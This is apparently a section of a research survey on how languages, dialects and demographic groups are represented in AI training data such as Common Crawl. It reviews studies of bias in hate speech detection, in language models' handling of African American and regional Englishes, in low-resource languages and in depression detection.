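Common Crawl, the archive behind most pretraining corpora, publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. It identifies the main language of each HTML page with CLD2, described in the previous section, which recognises 160 languages, and it publishes the percentage of pages in each. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares Common Crawl's page counts by language with the number of speakers worldwide and with the datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. The last column of the table shows each language's share of pages divided by its share of speakers.

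| Language | Hugging Face data, by size | Common Crawl pages | World's speakers | Pages ÷ speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.4% | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 0.5% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| German | 0.3% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 3.1% | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| French | 0.4% | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 0.2% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

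English has by far the most web pages, but German and Japanese have more per speaker. How well a language is represented online seems to depend on wealth as much as on whether the language is English. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) plots each language's number of speakers against the number of web addresses in it. It similarly concludes that languages of wealthy countries are plentiful online, while those spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are scarce even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. The article adds that AI models are often less accurate in those languages as a result, but it doesn't test any models.

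English is even more dominant in Hugging Face datasets than in Common Crawl. By size, 57.4% of the data is in English-only datasets, and another 29.8% is in multilingual datasets that include English. These shares could be quite inaccurate, because only about a tenth of all datasets on the site are labeled by language. The labels cover 7,934 languages, but only 306 of them have a monolingual dataset.

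Joshi and colleagues described a similar concentration in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020). They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by the amount of labelled data and unlabelled text each had, using the size of a language's Wikipedia to measure its unlabelled text. Seven languages were in the top class, and nearly nine in ten were in the bottom one, with almost no data of either kind. Arabic was in the top class although it has only 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages, which shows that a language can have plenty of labelled data and still have little web text for its number of speakers.

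### Half the web or a fifth of it

Whether Common Crawl over-represents English depends on how much of the web is in English, and estimates vary widely. W3Techs, which tracks the technology that websites use, put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that English was the main language of 50.5% of pages across the million most visited sites. But *WWW State of Multilingualism*, updated in April 2026 by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at 20% of all web pages and 22% of those on the million most visited sites.

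Part of the difference comes from how each source counts sites with several languages. OBDILCI appears to count every language version of a site, and it reports an average of three versions per site for the top million sites. If 22% of those versions are in English, about 65% of the sites have an English version, which fits with English being the main language of half of them. The figures don't match for the whole web, where OBDILCI's average is 1.6 versions per site. Only about 32% of sites would then have an English version, far below W3Techs' 49.5%. Some of OBDILCI's figures are estimates rather than measurements, and the sources may also cover different sets of sites.

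Whether Common Crawl, at 42% English, has too much English depends on which estimate of the web's languages is right. If half the web is in English, the crawl has slightly too little, and its imbalance reflects who publishes web pages. If only a fifth is, the crawl doubles the share of English. It would also hold less than a third of the Chinese text it should, since OBDILCI estimates that 19% of web pages are in Chinese. Common Crawl said in 2024 that its data had always been biased towards English and that it wanted its crawls to better represent the languages on the web.

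### African languages and wrong labels

*AfirkaLLM Part 1* (October 2026), from the Data Science for Social Impact laboratory at the University of Pretoria, reports that 0.057% of Common Crawl's pages are in an African language, which would be about 1.1 million pages in a crawl of two billion. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but Common Crawl's labels cover only 28 of them. An equal split would give each of the 28 about 40,000 pages, but the real distribution is unlikely to be equal. In a larger collection that the laboratory assembled from many sources, Afrikaans and Kiswahili together make up about half the text.

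The 0.057% could be too low if identifiers label a Hausa page as Arabic or a Chichewa forum post as English (both the laboratory's examples). It could also be too high if they label spam or other languages as African. While enlarging its own corpus, the laboratory kept only pages on which two identifiers agreed, and just 109,062 of the 892,000 on its shortlist passed. This strict test probably rejected some genuine pages, but the result suggests that many of the other rejected pages had been wrongly labelled as African.

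*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer et al., 2022) is the best-known evidence of such errors. For the study, people read samples from 205 single-language corpora in five public multilingual collections. At least 15 of the corpora had no usable text, so a collection can list a language without containing any of it. In many other corpora, fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Languages with little data had the worst problems. Identifiers have improved since then, but they still make many errors. On the CommonLID test, which holds 373,230 lines of web text labelled by speakers of 109 languages and varieties, the largest general-purpose AI models scored about 24 points lower than specialised identifiers on a 100-point scale.

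The laboratory's headline, "Africa is 0.057% of the web", is broader than its count, which covers languages rather than people. The count evidently leaves out Arabic, which alone accounts for 0.7% of pages, and it leaves out everything Africans write in English, French or Portuguese. Counting web authors by country would be harder. Common Crawl assigns pages to continents by the ending of their web address, such as ".ng" for Nigeria, but this is impossible for ".com" and ".net". *Infini-News* (2026), a collection of 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl, could not determine a country for 41.9% of its sites, even though news sites tend to be easy to trace.

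### How much of a training corpus is social media

WebText, the OpenAI dataset mentioned in the previous section, and its open copy, OpenWebText, contain web pages linked from Reddit, not the Reddit posts themselves. Reddit's users therefore influenced whose writing was included. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) classifies both as social-media datasets. WebText is probably one origin of the common claim that language models learned mainly from Reddit.

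Common Crawl contains some social-media text. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit of the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, found social media sites among their largest sources, alongside news sites and encyclopedias. But *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl cannot collect pages that require a login, which excludes much social media. The sites with the most pages in Common Crawl in December 2025 included Blogspot, Wikipedia and eBay.

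Some developers add Reddit posts separately, which makes them easier to count. Soldaini and colleagues counted 89 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Reddit in Dolma, or 3% of its roughly 3.06 trillion. Dolma's total share of social media is somewhat higher because its web pages include forums. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes an English corpus with a larger share, listing a size of 59.1 for "Reddit + others" and 141.9 for one Common Crawl snapshot. Reddit and the others made up 29% of those two sources combined, and less of the whole corpus, which included three more snapshots. The corpus's developers discarded Reddit conversations that a toxicity detector scored at 0.5 or above, so it may under-represent speakers whose harmless posts such detectors misjudge as toxic.

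So Reddit is not the main source of any of these open corpora. Companies rarely publish what data their commercial models are trained on, so outsiders usually can't check whether Reddit is the main source for those. Dolma's Reddit data stopped being freely available to download after Reddit restricted access in 2023 (*FlexOlmo*, 2025).

*Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a web corpus by topic and put 4.8% of it under "Social Life". This figure is easy to misread as the share of text from social media, but the category covers pages about social life on any kind of site. It still gives some idea of how filters treat everyday subjects, since selecting pages the way FineWeb-Edu does, the educational corpus described in the previous section, cut the category's share to 1.3%.

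These proportions limit how far the surveys of platform users apply. Surveys of Twitter users help show who wrote a hate speech dataset collected there, but they are much less informative about a pretraining corpus, where the people who write news articles, company websites and blogs matter more. Social media may still matter a good deal for particular groups. Deas and colleagues could trace the sources of only 5% of the African American English texts in C4, but many of those came from a category that includes social media and forums.

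### Mental-health datasets and social-media research

Researchers who want software to detect depression or suicide risk have relied mainly on social media, where the data covers only people willing to discuss their mental health in public. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 datasets from other sources, such as clinical notes, interviews and essays. Of these, 62.2% were in English and 17.8% in Chinese. Korean, Polish, Greek, Japanese, Thai and Arabic together made up 13.3%, and the rest contained more than one language. English therefore dominates these datasets too. They also have selection biases of their own, since clinical records cover only people who reached a clinic.

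The 62.2% is not comparable with the 39% for hate speech, because Tonneau and colleagues counted only eight languages, not including Chinese. Puspo and colleagues used English search terms, which probably missed some datasets described only in other languages. They also counted each dataset once, although sizes ranged from 56 to 267,964 items.

Studies of social media can be counted by the country of the people they examine. Septiandri and colleagues, whose review of 420 papers from a social-media conference appears in the first section, found that 27% used data only from the United States, and 12% used only non-Western data. To rank countries, they divided each paper into fractions. If 80% of a paper's users were American and 20% Japanese, the United States got 0.8 of a paper and Japan 0.2. They then calculated

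ratio = country's share of all papers ÷ country's share of the world's population.

The United States had 45% of the papers, for a ratio of 10.6. Britain's ratio was 5.4, Japan's 3.4, India's 0.36 and China's 0.17. Very small countries can have extreme ratios, such as Malta's 38, which comes from a single paper. The American figure also rests partly on an assumption, because platform usage rates stand in for user locations in the 181 papers that did not report them. It therefore reflects where the platforms' users are as well as whom researchers chose to study.

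### Under-represented compared with whom

China's ratio of 0.17 means that its people appear in these papers about a sixth as often as they would if countries were represented in proportion to their populations. Comparing against Twitter's users is also valid, and by that measure the papers might include a fair number of Chinese people or even too many, because Twitter is blocked in China.

Whether a country is underrepresented in a dataset depends on the population used for comparison. Suppose a country has 1% of the authors in an English hate speech dataset, 1% of Twitter's English-speaking users, 3% of those on Facebook and Instagram, and 6% of the world's English speakers. Its share of the dataset's authors equals its share of English-speaking Twitter users, but is only a third of its share on Facebook and Instagram and a sixth of its share of all English speakers.

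The right standard of comparison for a dataset depends on its purpose. A company that moderates posts on X or Facebook can reasonably compare its training data with the posts on that platform. For a general-purpose chatbot, the number of speakers of each language is a better standard, because the company hopes to sell to people who have never used either platform. For hate speech detection, it may be better to count the targets of abuse than the people who post, because targets need the detector to work even if they never post.

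The number of speakers also depends on whether second-language speakers are counted. The 18.5% for English in Wilson and colleagues' table must include them, since native English speakers are only about 5% of the world's population. English's share of Common Crawl is about 2.3 times the first figure and about eight times the second.

A proportional share of a dataset may not contain enough text for a model to learn a language. A language with 100,000 speakers has about 0.0012% of the world's people, so its share of a two-billion-page crawl would be roughly 24,000 pages, compared with the crawl's 840 million pages in English.

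## Tests of how well models handle different groups' text

Researchers test how well a model handles different groups' language by running it on text from each group and comparing its accuracy. A fair comparison is hard because groups differ in what they write about and how much they write at a time, as well as in dialect. Researchers can instead rewrite the same text in two dialects, but the rewritten version may not resemble what anyone actually writes.

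### Taggers that learned from newspapers

Early tests used part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In 2015, Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard tested English and German taggers trained on articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Frankfurter Rundschau*. In both languages, the taggers made fewer errors on text by older people. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the writers' gender and region, and differences in vocabulary did not fully explain it.

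In the same year, Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard compared three taggers on African American English (AAE) in *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*. They searched for geotagged tweets with spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "skreet" for "street". One annotator then labelled 100 sentences with such spellings and 100 without. The Stanford tagger, trained on news, got 74.5% of words right in the ordinary sentences and 61.4% in those with AAE spellings. The gap was smaller for the two taggers already adapted to Twitter, at 4.2 points for GATE (83.3% and 79.1%) and 0.4 points for ARK (77.9% and 77.5%).

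The smaller gaps fit the idea that missing text caused the errors, since newspapers contain few casual spellings of any kind. But the test covered only three taggers, which also differ in other ways. The researchers chose only AAE sentences with an unusual spelling, which probably made the gap larger than it would be for AAE speakers' tweets as a whole. They also kept only tweets that langid.py classified as English. This may have made the gap smaller, because langid.py discards some AAE, perhaps including the sentences that are hardest to tag.

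### Hate speech on an ordinary day

Many hate speech datasets come from keyword searches, so a detector's score on them may be a poor guide to how it performs on everyday posts. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead built a test set by sampling at random from the nearly complete day of tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues collected in September 2022. They drew 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries whose Twitter users write mostly in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. The total was 240,000 tweets, not counting retweets. They inferred each author's country from the location in the profile, so people who left it blank could not be included in a country sample.

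Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the final label. Hateful tweets attacked or threatened someone because of a characteristic such as religion or gender, while ordinary insults and swearing counted as offensive. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets are plainly harmless and therefore easy to agree on. On average, only 0.7% were hateful.

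Tonneau and colleagues tested public hate speech detectors, the toxicity detector Perspective from Google's parent company, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They measured average precision. To calculate it, one ranks all tweets from most to least likely to be hateful, according to the detector. For each truly hateful tweet, one works out what share of the tweets ranked at least that high are hateful, and then averages these shares. If there are three hateful tweets, and they rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the average precision is

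(1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) ÷ 3 = 60%.

A random ranking scores roughly the share of tweets that are hateful.

Averaged over all the models, languages and countries, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets. The same models scored 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of hand-written test sentences. Much of this gap arises because hateful text is far rarer in the random tweets. About two thirds of the sentences in the original English HateCheck are hateful, so even a random ranking would score nearly 70% on it, compared with under 1% on the random tweets. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much worse the models are at distinguishing hateful text in real tweets.

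The low score still matters for moderators, who have to work with real tweets. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that a platform using the best public detectors would need people to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. In Turkish, reviewing 10% would catch only about 40%. A common error was to classify offensive tweets as hateful. On average, 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best detector ranked highest in each sample were offensive but not hateful.

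The two language models did worse than the specialised detectors, but the scoring method put them at a disadvantage. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. That allows only four possible scores, so thousands of tweets tie, and average precision favours detectors whose scores make finer distinctions. Both models are also small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters each (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

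Scores for the best model in each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. French (37.7%) and Spanish (34.1%) account for most of that difference. English scored 10.1%, about the same as Arabic (10.2%) and slightly below Indonesian (11.1%), although it had the most labelled posts of any language in the study (590,142, compared with 18,071 for French).

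### Why India scored above the United States

The United States ranked third of the four countries, though it should have ranked first if detectors worked best for the people who dominate the datasets.

| Country | Share of tweets that are hateful | Best detector | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | Perspective | 42.9% (±5.8) |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | Locally trained | 30.9% (±1.3) |
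| United States | 0.5% | Perspective | 12.3% (±3.4) |
| Kenya | 0.2% | Perspective | 9.1% (±6.1) |

These scores are hard to compare because hateful tweets are more common in some countries than in others. Suppose a detector catches half of all hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10,000 Indian tweets, 170 are hateful. The detector catches 85 of them and wrongly flags about 98 other tweets, so 46% of its flags are correct. In 10,000 Kenyan tweets, it catches 10 of the 20 hateful ones and wrongly flags about 100 others, so only 9% of its flags are correct. The detector distinguishes hateful from harmless tweets equally well in both countries, yet these results differ about as much as the real scores for India and Kenya.

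The Kenyan score is also very uncertain, because it rests on 31 hateful tweets. It could easily be higher than the American one. (The Indian count has a smaller problem. The paper gives 430 hateful tweets, which would be 2.2% of the sample, not 1.7%.)

The rarity of hate can't explain the Nigerian result, since hate was rarer in the Nigerian sample than in the American one. The best detector there was trained on Nigerian tweets and scored 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. This is the study's strongest sign that training on text from the right country helps. However, Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that they partly based the instructions for HateDay's annotators on those used to label the Nigerian detector's training data. Unlike Perspective, the detector was therefore trained on much the same definition of hate as the test used.

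In India the result was the opposite. Five detectors built for Indian languages or Indian English scored at most 7.8%, compared with 42.9% for Perspective. They were a poor match for this test because their developers had trained them to find abuse in general, and four were mainly for Kannada, Marathi, Bengali or Tamil, so local training evidently isn't enough when the task differs.

Tonneau and colleagues propose another explanation, that detectors do well where researchers have studied the kinds of hate people actually post. Religious hatred, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of the hate in the Indian sample, and several Indian datasets focus on religion. Much of the hate in the American sample was political, which academic datasets tend to neglect. Across the 12 samples, average precision correlated strongly with how well the targets in existing datasets matched those in HateDay (0.76),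 but not significantly with the number of labelled posts (−0.47).

The correlation rests on only twelve data points, which are not fully independent because the English and American samples share the same datasets and detectors. It also does not adjust for how common hate is. If the explanation holds, though, the detectors still have a sampling problem, because the datasets cover the wrong topics. A team could miss the right topics even if it collected posts from a perfectly balanced set of authors.

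### Wrong labels as the rival explanation

A detector can also work poorly for a group with plenty of posts in the data if annotators misjudged those posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They used the 2016 model described in the section on filters to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

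They then trained a detector on each set. The detector trained on the smaller set wrongly flagged 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English. For the larger set, the corresponding rates for the "abusive" label were 26.0% and 4.5%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem in the smaller set, where the detector correctly classified 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones.

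A detector can have such high accuracy and such a high false-alarm rate only if annotators labelled very few of the AAE tweets non-offensive. With an error rate of 5.7% and a false-alarm rate of 46.3%, that share can be at most about 12% (5.7 ÷ 46.3). The dataset was built by searching for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech database. As explained earlier, this method over-represents people who use slurs in a friendly way. Sampling and labelling therefore probably both affected the result, but the detector's errors alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

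Sap and colleagues also ran the detectors on tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. This avoids guessing race from dialect, a practice that Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, identify as a weakness of most work in the area. The detector trained on the smaller set rated tweets by Black authors as offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, separately trained detectors on five Twitter datasets, which were also more likely to flag tweets in AAE.

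Sap and colleagues isolated the effect of labelling by giving the same 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowdworkers and varying the information and instructions. One group received only the text, another was also told the tweet's likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The first group judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of its annotations of African American English (AAE) tweets. The share was 33.1% among workers told the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's race.

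This is good evidence that labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, but it doesn't show which labels are right. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also did not train a new detector on the revised labels, so they did not measure how much those labels would narrow the gap in false alarms.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying sampling and labelling independently. Researchers would collect one set of AAE tweets at random and another by searching for slurs. Crowdworkers and AAE speakers would each label both sets, and the researchers would train the same model on each of the four combinations. They would test all four detectors on new random tweets labelled by AAE speakers. If sampling causes the false alarms, training on random tweets should reduce them even with the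 crowdworkers' labels. If labelling causes them, training on the AAE speakers' labels should reduce them even with tweets found by searching for slurs.

A cheaper test would be to add more AAE tweets labelled by crowdworkers to an existing dataset. This should improve the model if the only problem was too little AAE in the data, but make it worse if the crowdworkers' labels are wrong. In either test, AAE speakers would have to label the test set, because with outsiders' labels many false alarms would be counted as correct.

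Developers now often use language models as annotators, but this may not remove bias from the labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on pairs of texts with the same content, one in AAE and one in standard English, and collected 144,402 labels for qualities such as toxicity and anger. As its title indicates, the models' labels reflected racial stereotypes.

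### African American English in newer models

At least one recent model can recognise grammatical features of AAE much better than earlier software could. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) asked models whether each of 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers contained any of five grammatical features, such as the "be" in "he be walking to school". They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 when it reasoned before answering and 0.69 when it did not. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65, and an older program built for the task scored 0.73.

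These are small models from April 2025, so the best current models may well do better. The test is also small, with the rarest feature occurring in only 11 excerpts, and a single linguist decided the correct answers.

When the same models continued the conversations, all of them used less AAE than the human speakers. This may not be a fault, since a speaker may want a chatbot to understand AAE without imitating it. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAE speakers rated chatbots less favourably the more AAE the chatbots used. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, found that three models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans when asked to write in the dialect.

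A model can also handle a dialect well and still be biased against its speakers. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study by adapting a linguistics experiment in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. They gave models tweets with the same meaning in AAE and in standard English, and asked what the people who wrote them were like. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the main result was that the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when the text named African Americans, but negative ones when only the dialect hinted at the writer's race. Hofmann and colleagues also found that the models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials.

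Larger models in that study handled AAE better and showed less open prejudice, but their hidden prejudice was stronger. Training on human feedback did not remove this hidden prejudice. The models tested, which included GPT-4, are now several generations old. A follow-up, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), used the same tweets and found more bias when a model compared the two versions directly than when it rated each one separately. This matters for tasks that involve comparing people, such as ranking job applicants.

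Feedback training may favour standard English. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's draft answers during this training, and *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a 2025 finding that reward models were about 4% less accurate on AAE. Biased labels could be the cause here too, since reward models learn from people's choices between answers.

### Regional Englishes

Tests on regional varieties of English also tend to find lower accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote questions in the grammar of several dialects without changing the knowledge needed to answer them. Singaporean English reduced accuracy the most. It differs from American English in more sentence structures than the other dialects do, and it leaves out some prepositions and forms of "be". The combined effect of several such features was not the sum of their separate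 effects.

Tests that use a program to rewrite text in a dialect probably understate how much accuracy models lose on that dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which models lost considerably more accuracy on questions that people had rewritten in African American English (AAE) than on questions that a program had rewritten with AAE grammar. People change a question's vocabulary, order and tone as well as its grammar.

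Researchers who use a language model to write the dialect face a similar difficulty. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends Hofmann's method to Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin, using questions about housing. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions of 260 tweets, and two native speakers checked them. The test therefore covers features the model already associated with Nigerian English, and may miss features that were rare in its training data. *Far Out* (2026) instead tests models on Australian and Indian slang, which grammatical rules could not generate.

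### Languages with little text

Even a leading model can get most questions wrong in a language with almost no text online. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests common sense, such as how to use everyday objects, in more than 100 languages. On the part with the same questions in every language, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 100% right in English and 32% in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria. GPT-5.4 got 99% in Peruvian Spanish and 28% in Ekpeye. All seven commercial models listed had a gap of at least 66 percentage points between their best and worst languages.

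Translation quality also varies between groups of languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by having them translate text through a series of languages and checking how much of the meaning survived. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 for the languages with the most text and 75.4 for African and South American languages. The next best model for African and South American languages scored 43.7.

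Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had more than 50 models translate English into 29 languages and back. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, so going from 0.001% to 0.01% of pages was associated with about as much improvement as going from 1% to 10%. If the relationship is causal, a small amount of new text would help a scarce language far more than a common one.

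The correlation can't establish that more text makes models perform better, because companies also put more work into languages with more text. Every major laboratory does dedicated training and testing for the ten languages in Burkert and colleagues' top group. Korean and Arabic are in that group even though Czech and Indonesian have more pages in Common Crawl. Comparing such exceptions with languages that have similar amounts of text would help separate the effect of the text from that of the extra work.

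For languages with a moderate amount of text, the quality of answers depends heavily on which model people can use. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages. The leading models averaged between 79% and 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, but no open-source or medically specialised model exceeded 60%. The scores of the middle half of the models spanned 8.5 points in English and 44.4 in Zulu. A Zulu speaker who chooses a model by its English score could therefore get one that performs very poorly in Zulu.

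### Whether larger models have closed the gaps

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's difficulty with a language from its lack of knowledge about the places where people speak it. It contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from exams and licence tests in 91 languages and 86 countries, each with an English translation. It also sorts the questions by the knowledge they require. Some cover widely documented local facts, such as major historical events, and others cover facts found mainly in local sources, such as those about traditional instruments and regional cooking. Random guessing would get 25% right.

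| Model | All questions, original language | All questions, in English | Widely documented local facts | Facts from local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5% | 71.3% | 86.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 67.3% | 64.7% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 59.9% | 60.7% | 68.5% | 46.9% |
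| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 45.1% | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 54.5% | 59.2% | 65.4% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.7% | 47.0% | 38.4% | 29.5% |

(The last two columns are for questions in the original language.)

The best models now do better on questions in the original languages than on the English translations. This suggests that, on average across the 91 languages, the language of the question is no longer their main obstacle. It doesn't prove that they know these languages better than English, because translation may have removed clues or introduced errors. The average can also hide a few languages in which a model fails, as in Ekpeye.

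The disadvantage outside English shrank as models grew in four of the five families of open models that Romanou and colleagues tested in different sizes. Llama's fell from 12.3 points to 4.7 and Gemma 3's from 5.7 to 0.8, while the larger version of the Swiss model Apertus did slightly worse. Romanou and colleagues nevertheless report no reliable sign that larger open models narrow the gap.

The gap in local knowledge was wider in the larger versions of Gemma 3 than in the smaller ones. Accuracy rose with size by 10.8 points on facts from local sources and by 18 points on widely documented facts. The gap grew partly because the smallest models are close to guessing on everything, so their scores can't drop much further on local facts. But the commercial models, which are not close to guessing, still did 14.5 points worse on local facts. Missing local text is a likely but unproven explanation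 for this gap, because obscure facts may be harder in any country.

Models improve over time for many reasons besides size. Gemma 4 is only slightly larger than the biggest Gemma 3 but scored 7.4 points higher in the original languages. In Burkert and colleagues' translation test, the average score for languages with little text rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive releases, while the average for languages with plenty of text rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap fell from 0.49 to 0.34.

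Smaller gaps remain even in languages with tens or hundreds of millions of speakers. *IndicDBBench* (2026) asked models to turn questions into database queries. GPT-5.6 Luna got 50.8% right in English but averaged 6.5 points lower across Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. Its accuracy fell less in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Sarvam 105B, an open model trained specifically for Indian languages, still had a gap of 7.0 points.

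## Studies of whether conclusions hold for people outside the sample

Researchers also use posts to draw conclusions about people, for instance that depressed people write "I" more often or that voters prefer a certain candidate. Such conclusions can hold for the people in the sample but not for others. One way to check is to repeat the analysis on a group that earlier samples mostly left out.

### Depression in Black and white Americans' posts

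Psychologists have repeatedly found that people with depression use more first-person singular pronouns ("I", "me", "my") and more negative words. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds for Black Americans, whom earlier studies had under-represented. They recruited 2,179 Black and white English speakers in the United States, who shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. After dropping people who had written fewer than 300 words, they matched Black and white participants by age and gender. This left 434 people in each group, about three quarters of them women. The median white participant had written about 14,300 words and the median Black participant about 12,600.

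Rai and colleagues found that white participants with more severe depression used "I" more. They found no such relationship among Black participants, although Black participants used "I" more often overall and varied about as much. They also found 23 topics expressing negative emotion that were linked to depression in the whole sample. For five of these, including self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, the link held only among white participants. They found no significant racial difference for the other 18, so the study doesn't rule out signs of depression in Black people's posts.

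They then trained a separate model on each group's posts to predict depression scores and tested each model on people from both groups who were not in its training data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Posts used for training | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants' | 0.204 | 0.126 |

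A correlation of 0.392 means the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in scores, and one of 0.13 means less than 2%.

Training on Black people's posts made no difference to the accuracy of predictions for them, which suggests that a lack of their text was not the only problem. Correcting the racial balance of this training set would not have improved predictions for Black users. This is close to the experiment that the first section called for, in which researchers change only whose text a model learns from.

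With 434 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.126 runs from about 0.03 to 0.22, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. The small number of participants can't be the whole explanation, because the model for white participants learned from equally few people, but fainter signs of depression might take a larger sample to find. Rai and colleagues go too far in saying that matching ruled out other explanations. They matched only on age and gender, so differences in income or education could also have contributed. They address the concern that the questionnaire works less well for Black people by citing earlier studies in which it measured depression similarly across racial groups.

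### Why more posts might not help

According to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, Rai's team repeated the experiment many times because they suspected a mistake. In their paper, they suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the setting may matter more than the speakers. Facebook posts are public, many people consider it taboo to disclose mental illness, and Black people who disclose it may also face racism. Black people might instead express depression in private messages or in therapy. If De Freitas is right, even a representative sample of Facebook posts would miss those expressions.

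Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, questioned Rai and colleagues' result. Models usually do best on the kind of text they were trained on, yet the one trained on Black participants' posts did better on white participants (0.204) than on Black participants (0.126). Wang thought this cast doubt on the findings, but with samples this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. It could also arise if both groups show depression in some of the same ways but white participants show it more clearly. Wang's stronger objection is that Rai and colleagues used an older language model, BERT, without adjusting it to the task, and a better model might find signs that theirs missed.

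A later study, *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025), used a newer model and a more private setting, with transcripts of fewer than 190 clinical interviews. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini detected depression better than an older model specialised in mental health, especially for Hispanic participants. Racial gaps remained, and neither instructions to treat groups equally nor additional examples reliably narrowed them. These results are weak evidence against De Freitas's explanation, because only three Hispanic and nine African American participants had depression.

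The linguistic signs of depression can also be unstable within a single group. In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*, the correlation between participants' use of "sadness" words and their depressive symptoms was 0.26 when the researchers combined the social-media posts, but ranged from 0.05 to 0.21 when they analysed the four rounds of posts separately. A marker that varies this much could appear in one racial group and not another partly by chance.

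### Balancing a depression dataset

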